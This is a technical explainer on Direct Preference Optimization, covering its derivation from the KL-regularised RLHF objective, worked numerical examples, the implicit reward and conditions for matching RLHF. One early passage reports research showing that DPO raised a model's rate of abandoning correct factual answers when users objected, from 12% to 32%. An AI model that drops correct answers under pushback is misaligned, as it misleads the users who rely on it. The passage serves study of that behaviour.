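# Direct Preference Optimization: its objective, its margin, and how to test claims about its mechanism

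## Preference data, reward models and KL-regularised training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It is part of post-training, which turns a model that can only continue text into one that answers requests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it at Stanford in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Until then, RLHF had needed a second network to score responses and a reinforcement-learning loop to raise the scores. Many open models now go through a DPO stage.

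A model usually behaves differently after DPO. We can ask what changed, and how much of the change could have been worked out from the loss alone (the quantity that training minimises). Both questions matter in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped a correct answer to a factual question once the user objected. The test used 1,000 questions and 11 wordings of the objection. The rate was 12% before DPO and 32% after, yet the DPO data contained practically no such exchanges. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of those. About half the data came from a single pair of models, one writing every chosen (preferred) response and the other every rejected one. Training on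 that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels swapped gave 0.6%.

### One prompt and two responses

Suppose a user asks "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", and consider two responses, "Six minutes." and "It depends." A language model gives each of them a probability. It works through the response in tokens (words or pieces of words), giving each token a probability in light of the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

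$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response with its $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ the policy, the field's name for the model in training. Say (the figures are invented) that the three tokens of "Six minutes." have probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The response then has probability 0.09. If the tokens of "It depends." have 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, that response has probability 0.18, twice as much.

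The product of several hundred such factors is extremely small, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of "Six minutes." is about −2.41 and that of "It depends." is about −1.71. An extra token can never raise the sum, so a long, excellent answer often has a lower log-probability than a short, useless one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers by raising the log-probability of every token in them. If the example is "Six minutes.", its probability rises from 0.09. Since the probabilities of all responses sum to one, some other responses must become less likely, but the example does not determine which. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so it also identifies a response to make less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such relative judgements are often easier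 to collect than expert demonstrations. According to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, a strong model rather than a person picks the preferred response in most of today's popular datasets.

### From preferences to a reward

To train on comparisons one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

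$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "Six minutes." and "It depends." have equal rewards, judges split evenly. If the reward for "Six minutes." is higher by 1, it gets 73% of the votes, and if it is higher by 3, it gets 95%. Predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

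The assumption is strong. No set of scores can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to the combined preferences of two groups with opposite tastes represent them as a single judge with weak preferences.

In classic RLHF a separate network, the reward model, learns the scores. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard recipe: copy the SFT model, add a linear layer that outputs a single number, and minimise

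$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset, with $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. This is ordinary binary classification. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones.

### The KL-regularised objective

The policy could now simply maximise the learned reward, but the reward model is only reliable on the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy under enough pressure will find strange responses with undeservedly high scores. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen starting model, the reference model, usually the SFT model itself. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

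$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. The average runs over responses that the policy itself produces. Moving probability onto something the reference model almost never wrote is therefore expensive, while abandoning a response the reference model liked costs comparatively little.

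Back to the egg. The reference model gives "Six minutes." 0.09, "It depends." 0.18 and everything else 0.73. Suppose training moves these to 0.27, 0.06 and 0.67, with the proportions inside "everything else" unchanged. The divergence is about 0.17. The full KL-regularised objective weighs that against the gain in reward. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

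where the sum is the expected reward and $\beta$ sets the price of movement. Training maximises the average of $J$ over all prompts.

If "Six minutes." gets a reward of 1, "It depends." gets −1 and all other responses get 0, expected reward rises by 0.30, from −0.09 to 0.21. The new policy scores higher than the reference model on the KL-regularised objective as long as $\beta$ is below roughly 1.7. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

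One cannot differentiate this objective directly, because the policy generates text by sampling discrete tokens. The standard tool has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability from each score. PPO then makes responses that score higher than expected more likely, and clips each update to prevent abrupt changes in the policy. As Liu and colleagues note, the expected scores come from another network, the critic. Training therefore involves running four networks (the policy, reference, reward model and critic) and constantly generating text. In the pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and PPO (in a variant that mixed in some pre-training) took 60. *Large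 Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites these figures but cautions that they do not cover the whole cost of post-training.

### What DPO removed, and who uses it

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, traces the development of DPO from Christiano and colleagues in 2017, who learned rewards from human comparisons where rewards were hard to write by hand, through Ouyang and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues then dropped the separate reward model, the critic, the sampling during training and the reinforcement-learning loop, but kept the reference model, $\beta$, the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry assumption. The result is a single classification loss. For each pair, the loss depends only on the margin, which is how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one, relative to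 the reference model.

In the original DPO paper's experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Adoption took some months. According to Lambert, people first had to find the right data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates, before Zephyr-β in October 2023 started a run of DPO-trained models that included Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct.

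Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 give DPO quite different places in training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) keep that order in *Olmo 3*. For their reasoning model, they took every chosen response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected response from a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the strong model's answers had made their own model worse, but using the same kind of answers as the chosen responses in DPO improved it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO mainly trains a model to imitate the chosen response.

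*Limite 1B* (2026) places a short DPO run between a long distillation stage (training to match a stronger model) and reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of fully open models, instead puts DPO after RLVR. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running DPO on more than 200,000 pairs judged by a frontier model. Training in *Ministral 3* (2026) reintroduces a reward model. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the result. *Ministral 3* reports that this online variant clearly beat DPO on a fixed dataset.

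"After DPO" can describe models with different training histories. In Olmo 3, the model entering DPO has had only supervised fine-tuning, whereas in Apertus 1.5 it has already had reinforcement learning. The preference pairs may also come from the policy itself or from other sources. A finding about one pipeline therefore may not apply to another.

Not everyone uses DPO. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the post-training stages of NVIDIA's model as SFT, reinforcement learning across many environments, and RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes RLHF as a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Lambert's course slides (*Lecture 6*) count Nemotron 3 among the users of a DPO mixture, which does not match these reports, but the developers' own reports are the safer source. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories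 have the engineers to use a method that could produce a better one.

### Three levels of mechanism claim

A mechanism claim is a statement about what causes the change in behaviour after DPO. It can concern the loss, the course of training, or the inside of the network, and each kind of claim requires different evidence.

Claims about the loss need only the formula and the data, which together explain much of the sycophancy result. Blank and colleagues reason that if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give to a response. The trained model should then drift towards whatever the writer of the chosen responses does more often than the other writer, including giving in to users. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 DPO runs with different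 pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect the gap in size, and the swapped labels are probably better evidence. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which is also consistent with this explanation because SFT doesn't use the rejected responses. A pattern that follows from the loss, the data and the architecture is a baseline prediction, so finding it in a model confirms the prediction but reveals little about the model's internals.

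Rafailov and colleagues present the gradient of the loss "for a mechanistic understanding of DPO". It shows that each step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the model orders wrongly. But because all pairs share the same weights, the push on one pair doesn't guarantee where its probabilities will be after thousands of steps. Lambert describes a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses could still drift down. Claims about how these probabilities change therefore require recording log-probabilities throughout training.

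The loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset, and hardly any of those involve a user pushing back. Something about how OLMo-3-7B represents agreement, quality or the user therefore has to explain how training on these pairs affects the test results, but the loss can't be used to determine which part of the network is responsible. *Represented but misread* (2026), an example of work on the network itself, argues that post-training changes how models read out information that they represent. It compares six base models with their post-trained versions and, for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, follows the change from one stage's checkpoint to the next. Researchers can separate the effect of DPO from that of the stages around it only because the developers of those three model families released the intermediate checkpoints.

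### Terms for the inside of the network

The models discussed here are mostly transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP neuron is a single unit in a layer's feed-forward block (the multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. When the neuron is active, it adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream.

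Researchers read these activations mainly with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether the model is about to agree with the user. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find the concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses in Olmo 3's preference data. Although the method analyses a network's activations, this finding describes the dataset, so it supports a claim about what the loss rewards.

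Other methods intervene in the model's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, to measure how behaviour changes. A steering direction is a vector added to or subtracted from the activations to change behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a Llama model's training prompts. When they steered along a trait's direction during training, the finished model showed much less of that trait.

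LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. This product has low rank by construction, so a low-rank weight change after DPO training with LoRA is due to LoRA, not DPO.

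## Deriving the DPO loss

For any given reward, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. The formula is hard to use for training because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved it for the reward, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. When they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, the sum cancelled, leaving a loss on the policy alone.

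Every step uses the same small example. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1.

### The best policy for a known reward

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, and so is the expected reward, so both fit under one sum. For a single prompt the objective is

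$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A policy identical to the reference model has no penalty and scores 1.1, its expected reward. A policy that always answers B gets the highest possible reward, 2, but its penalty is log(1/0.3), about 1.20, so it scores 0.80, which is lower than the reference model's score.

To find the best policy, write the reward as a logarithm as well, $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, and merge the two terms:

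$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to one. In the example they are 1.359 for A, 2.217 for B and 0.2 for C, which makes 3.776. This total is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

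$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum only at $\pi = \pi^*$ (Gibbs' inequality), so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer of the objective. In the example, $\pi^*$ assigns probability 0.360 to A, 0.587 to B and 0.053 to C, and the objective's value is log 3.776, about 1.33.

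The full objective averages $J$ over prompts. If the policy can take any distribution on each prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues assume, we can maximise $J$ separately for each prompt. A real network doesn't have quite that freedom because it uses the same weights for all prompts.

The exponential also has a more intuitive explanation. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the score, so reward minus penalty, $r - \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, must be the same for every response. In the example, it is 1.33 for A, B and C. Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, a fixed difference in reward corresponds to a fixed multiple of that ratio, and the size of the multiple depends on β. At β = 0.1, A would have less than 0.01% of the probability and B would have nearly all of it.

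### Earlier work on the formula

Rafailov and colleagues present this optimum as a known result. The oldest work they cite for it is *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007), which trained simulated robot arms. Its algorithm multiplies the current policy's probabilities by a transformed reward, renormalises, and refits the policy to the result. This precursor does not derive the formula, because it has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mulling and Altun, 2010) added a limit on the information lost in each update and obtained an exact update step.

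In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) similarly maximised expected improvement subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the policy that had collected the data. Here β is the Lagrange multiplier on the cap, set to the value at which the constraint just holds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the old policy times an exponential, divided by a partition function. The exponent contains the advantage (how much better an action turned out than the average from that state) where the formula above has the reward. They then trained a network towards this target by weighted supervised learning.

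For language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduced a learned reward with a KL penalty and maximised it with PPO. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) remark that the 2019 paper mentions the optimal policy briefly, without deriving it. Their own proof is essentially the rearrangement above. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents and notes that the same algebra justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

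Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the odds of B against A start at 0.6, and the reward difference of 1 multiplies them by $e$, to 1.63. This reading explains why the reference model belongs in the objective even when the reward is perfect. Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on B, and they argue that we wouldn't want a language model to produce only the best response.

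### From the policy back to the reward

PPO was still needed even though the optimum was known, because the optimum depends on $Z(x)$, which is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, too many to sum over. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling. But at β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, a response with reward 2 counts about 485 million times as much as a response with reward 0. A few rare responses can therefore dominate the average, and a sample will usually miss them.

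Rafailov and colleagues leave $Z(x)$ unknown and solve for the reward. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. It requires only the probabilities that two models assign to one response, which take little computation. The other term is unknown, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The table shows the whole calculation for the example.

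| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

A has a reward of 1 but an implicit reward of about −0.33, because each implicit reward is the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.33 here. Rafailov and colleagues interpret $\beta \log Z(x)$ as the soft value function of the reference policy. It is a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to the best responses, so it lies between the ordinary average (1.1) and the maximum (2). Responses with rewards above it gain probability under the optimal policy, and those with rewards below it lose probability. A negative implicit reward therefore means only that the policy makes a response less likely than the reference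 model did, which happens even to a decent response when enough probability goes to better ones.

The implicit rewards differ by exactly the same amounts as the rewards. B exceeds A by 0.671 + 0.329 = 1 in implicit reward and by 1 in reward, and A exceeds C by 1 in both.

### Why the partition function cancels

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for the reward gives

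$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)\right)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, which cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. In the example, the judges prefer B to A with probability σ(1), about 73%, whether we compute it from the rewards or the implicit rewards.

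The partition function cancels because judges compare two responses to the same prompt. If they compared responses to different prompts, the difference between the two log partition functions would remain. The log partition function would also remain if a judge rated a single response and approved it with probability $\sigma(r)$, because that probability depends on the level of the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings of more than two responses using the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of picking a response at each step is its $e^r$ divided by the sum of $e^r$ over the responses still available. Adding the same constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the probability doesn't change. For the order B, A, C it is 0.665 × 0.731, about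 0.49, on either scale. With two responses the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that practitioners use the ranking version far less.

### The logistic loss

The formula for the preference probability contains $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the judges' reward, which is what we are trying to find. But we do have the judges' choices. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replace $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle that trains an ordinary reward model. If the choices are independent, it amounts to minimising the average negative log-probability of a choice:

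$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The expression inside σ is the margin, and $-\log \sigma$ of the margin is the logistic loss. Replacing $r_\phi$ with the implicit reward in the loss for a separate reward model gives this formula. Computing the loss requires no sampling, because the dataset already contains every response whose probability appears in the formula.

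We can use the example to check that minimising this loss leads to the right policy. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and each comparison has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Suppose we have unlimited judgements, spread evenly over the three pairs. The judges prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% and B to C 88%.

The average loss is lowest when the predicted frequencies equal the real ones, which requires B's implicit reward to be 1 above A's and A's to be 1 above C's. The policy must therefore make B 0.6 × $e$ = 1.63 times as likely as A, and A 2.5 × $e$ = 6.80 times as likely as C. Since the three probabilities must sum to one, A, B and C must have probabilities 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053. This is the same optimum as before, reached without computing $Z(x)$, because the network's output layer does the normalising that $Z(x)$ did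 in the formula.

The average loss at this optimum is still 0.51, because the judges disagree with one another and no model can predict all their choices. This argument only partly applies to real datasets, because they are finite and typically contain only a couple of responses per prompt.

### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$. All functions equivalent to a given reward form its equivalence class. For the three responses, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (4, 5, 3) belong to the same class, with $f(x) = 3$.

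They prove two lemmas about such classes. Lemma 1 restates a familiar property of the Bradley–Terry model, that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities. We could not tell from any number of comparisons whether the true rewards were (1, 2, 0) or (4, 5, 3).

By Lemma 2, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Adding 3 to every reward multiplies each term of the formula by $e^3$, about 20, and multiplies $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the probabilities remain 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so DPO could not work if the optimal policy depended on it.

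Rescaling the reward, however, does change the optimal policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect on this policy as dividing β by $c$. If we double the rewards in the example to (2, 4, 0), every response keeps its rank, but the optimum becomes 0.182, 0.808 and 0.010. The judges would now prefer B to A 88% of the time instead of 73%. Two reward functions can therefore order every pair identically, and have the same reward accuracy on any dataset, without being equivalent or leading to the same policy.

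Shifting the level of the reward doesn't change the optimum, but it can affect how easily reinforcement learning reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues argue that without the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, PPO's gradient estimates could have high variance. Earlier pipelines reduced this variance by training a value function or by subtracting the reward of a human-written response. The implicit reward needs no such correction, because the log-ratio is already normalised.

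### What Theorem 1 covers

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that replacing a separate reward network with a log-ratio of probabilities does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability and β is positive, every equivalence class of reward functions contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$.

To prove this, we take any reward $r$ and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is in the same class as $r$. By the inverted formula, the result equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $r$. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.33 from (1, 2, 0) gave (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33).

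Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one member of this form, for a fixed reference model and β. If there were two, they would differ by some $f(x)$, so one policy's probabilities would all be $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ times the other's. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero. DPO uses this member, which is the reward in the class for which $Z(x) = 1$.

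This is what Rafailov and colleagues mean when they say that DPO learns from preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". An implicit reward can produce any pattern of preferences that some reward can produce under the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model. Only the level of the reward on each prompt is lost. If three responses to another prompt had rewards of 101, 102 and 100 and the same reference probabilities as A, B and C, they would also have the same implicit rewards. We therefore can't use implicit rewards to decide which of two prompts received the better answers. A separate reward model's scores do have a level, but comparisons within prompts can't check it.

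Theorem 1 is general only within the preference model, so it excludes judges with cyclic preferences. It also guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but a particular network may be unable to represent that policy, and training may not find it. The condition on the reference model is easier to meet, because a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

The theorem also doesn't establish that DPO and a separate reward model learn the same thing from the same data. Both can represent every class, but a finite dataset doesn't single out one class, and the two methods may extend the preferences to new responses differently. Rafailov and colleagues list this among their open questions. They tested summarisation models trained on Reddit posts by applying them to news articles. At temperature 0, where the models always pick the most likely token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's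 summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. They call this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, though one shift from posts to articles can't settle the general question.

The theorem also doesn't determine β. It holds for every positive value, and the comparisons don't favour any particular one. If we run the three-response example with β = 0.5 and the original judgements, the implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1 between B and A and between A and C. But the gaps between the log-ratios have to double, so the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.182, 0.808 and 0.010. Both runs imply the same preferences for the judges but give B quite different probabilities.

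### What "secretly a reward model" means

The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, describes an exact identity. Any policy $\pi$ that gives each response a positive probability defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. When we substitute this reward into the formula for the optimal policy, the reference probabilities cancel and $Z(x) = 1$. The result is $\pi$ itself, so $\pi$ is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward.

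The identity holds for bad policies too. Suppose a failed training run leaves our example at 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. The implicit rewards are then −1.61, −1.10 and 1.39, and the policy is optimal for those rewards, although C is the response that the judges like least. Before training, when the policy equals the reference model, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so it doesn't rank any response above another. The DPO loss makes the implicit reward useful by fitting it to the labels. How well it then predicts preferences on new pairs has to be tested.

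Lambert thinks this is often misunderstood, because people take DPO to train a policy directly and overlook that it is learning a reward model. He also writes that DPO generates an optimal solution to the RLHF objective given the data. This is true for the implicit reward at every step of training, by the identity. The derivation supports the claim for the reward behind the judges' choices only if the implicit reward matches that reward up to a function of the prompt.

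The identity defines the score using the output probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so the score exists whether or not any layer of the policy represents how good a response is. The policy's probabilities alone are not enough to compute it. At the optimum of the example, the policy's log-probability gap between B and A is only 0.49, although their rewards differ by 1, because the reference model favoured A.

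## Checking when DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

DPO and RLHF share the KL-regularised objective, but they are guaranteed to reach the same policy only under five conditions. The judges' preferences have to fit the Bradley–Terry model, and every preference probability has to be strictly between 0 and 1. The comparisons have to cover the responses the policy can produce. The policy class (all the distributions the network can represent) has to contain the optimum, and training needs enough data and optimisation to reach it. The Bradley–Terry assumption matters less than one might expect.

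### Preferences that don't fit Bradley–Terry

No reward can explain cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so DPO and a separate reward model can only fit them approximately. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that even then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, provided some finite reward fits the comparisons best. The Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for that reward, so minimising one loss also minimises the other.

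When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum depends on which pairs people compared. Suppose the three responses from the derivation have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β = 1, and judges follow the cycle above with 73% agreement on each pair. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference model. If comparisons of A with B are four times as common as each of the others, A gets the highest fitted reward and its probability rises to 0.62. If comparisons of B with C are four times as common instead, B gets the highest reward. RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same data would change the policy in the same way. If judges do follow Bradley–Terry, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, all these mixtures of pairs lead to the same probabilities as before, 0.360, 0.587 and 0.053.

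Cyclic or mixed preferences can explain why a DPO-trained model differs from what its judges wanted, but not, by themselves, why it differs from an RLHF model trained on the same comparisons.

### Unanimous judges and single labels

The proof needs a finite best-fitting reward, and none exists if every judge prefers the same response. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a preference probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability at any β, so the KL penalty has no influence on the result.

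The margin can grow without bound even when judges disagree, if the dataset has too few judgements to show the disagreement. If 80% of judges prefer a response, the ideal margin is log 4, about 1.39. But if the dataset contains only one judgement of that pair, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A real network can't fit each pair separately, so similar pairs with opposite labels pull its weights in opposite directions and can keep the margins finite.

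In principle a reward model has the same problem, since its loss also keeps falling as the reward difference grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models are regularised and end up underfitted, which keeps the RLHF policy near the reference model. If the reward difference stops growing at 3, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 20. A DPO run that continues until the margin is 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Stopping DPO early also limits the margin, but then the stopping time, as well as β, affects how far the policy moves from the reference model.

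Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a different loss that gives the margin a target. In the notation used here, it penalises the squared distance between the margin and 1/2. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, one of which always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, while DPO pushes that probability to 1 at both values. In a toy problem with three responses and three consistent preferences, run for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. This demonstrates the mathematics, but it is little evidence of how far a language model gets in one or two passes over its data. IPO also doesn't recover the RLHF policy, because it maximises the probability of being preferred instead of the Bradley–Terry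 reward.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose judges only compare A with B, and we have unlimited judgements. The DPO loss is lowest when B's implicit reward is 1 above A's. The optimal policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), meets this condition. The policy (0.036, 0.059, 0.905) has the same loss because the ratio between A and B is the same, even though each has lost nine tenths of its probability to C.

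The optimal policy scores 1.33 on the KL-regularised objective, and the other policy scores −1.02, far below the untrained reference model's 1.1. The judges like response C least, but no comparison in the dataset includes it.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the general result. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does so after we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. When responses are long, almost all the responses that the policy can write are absent from the data.

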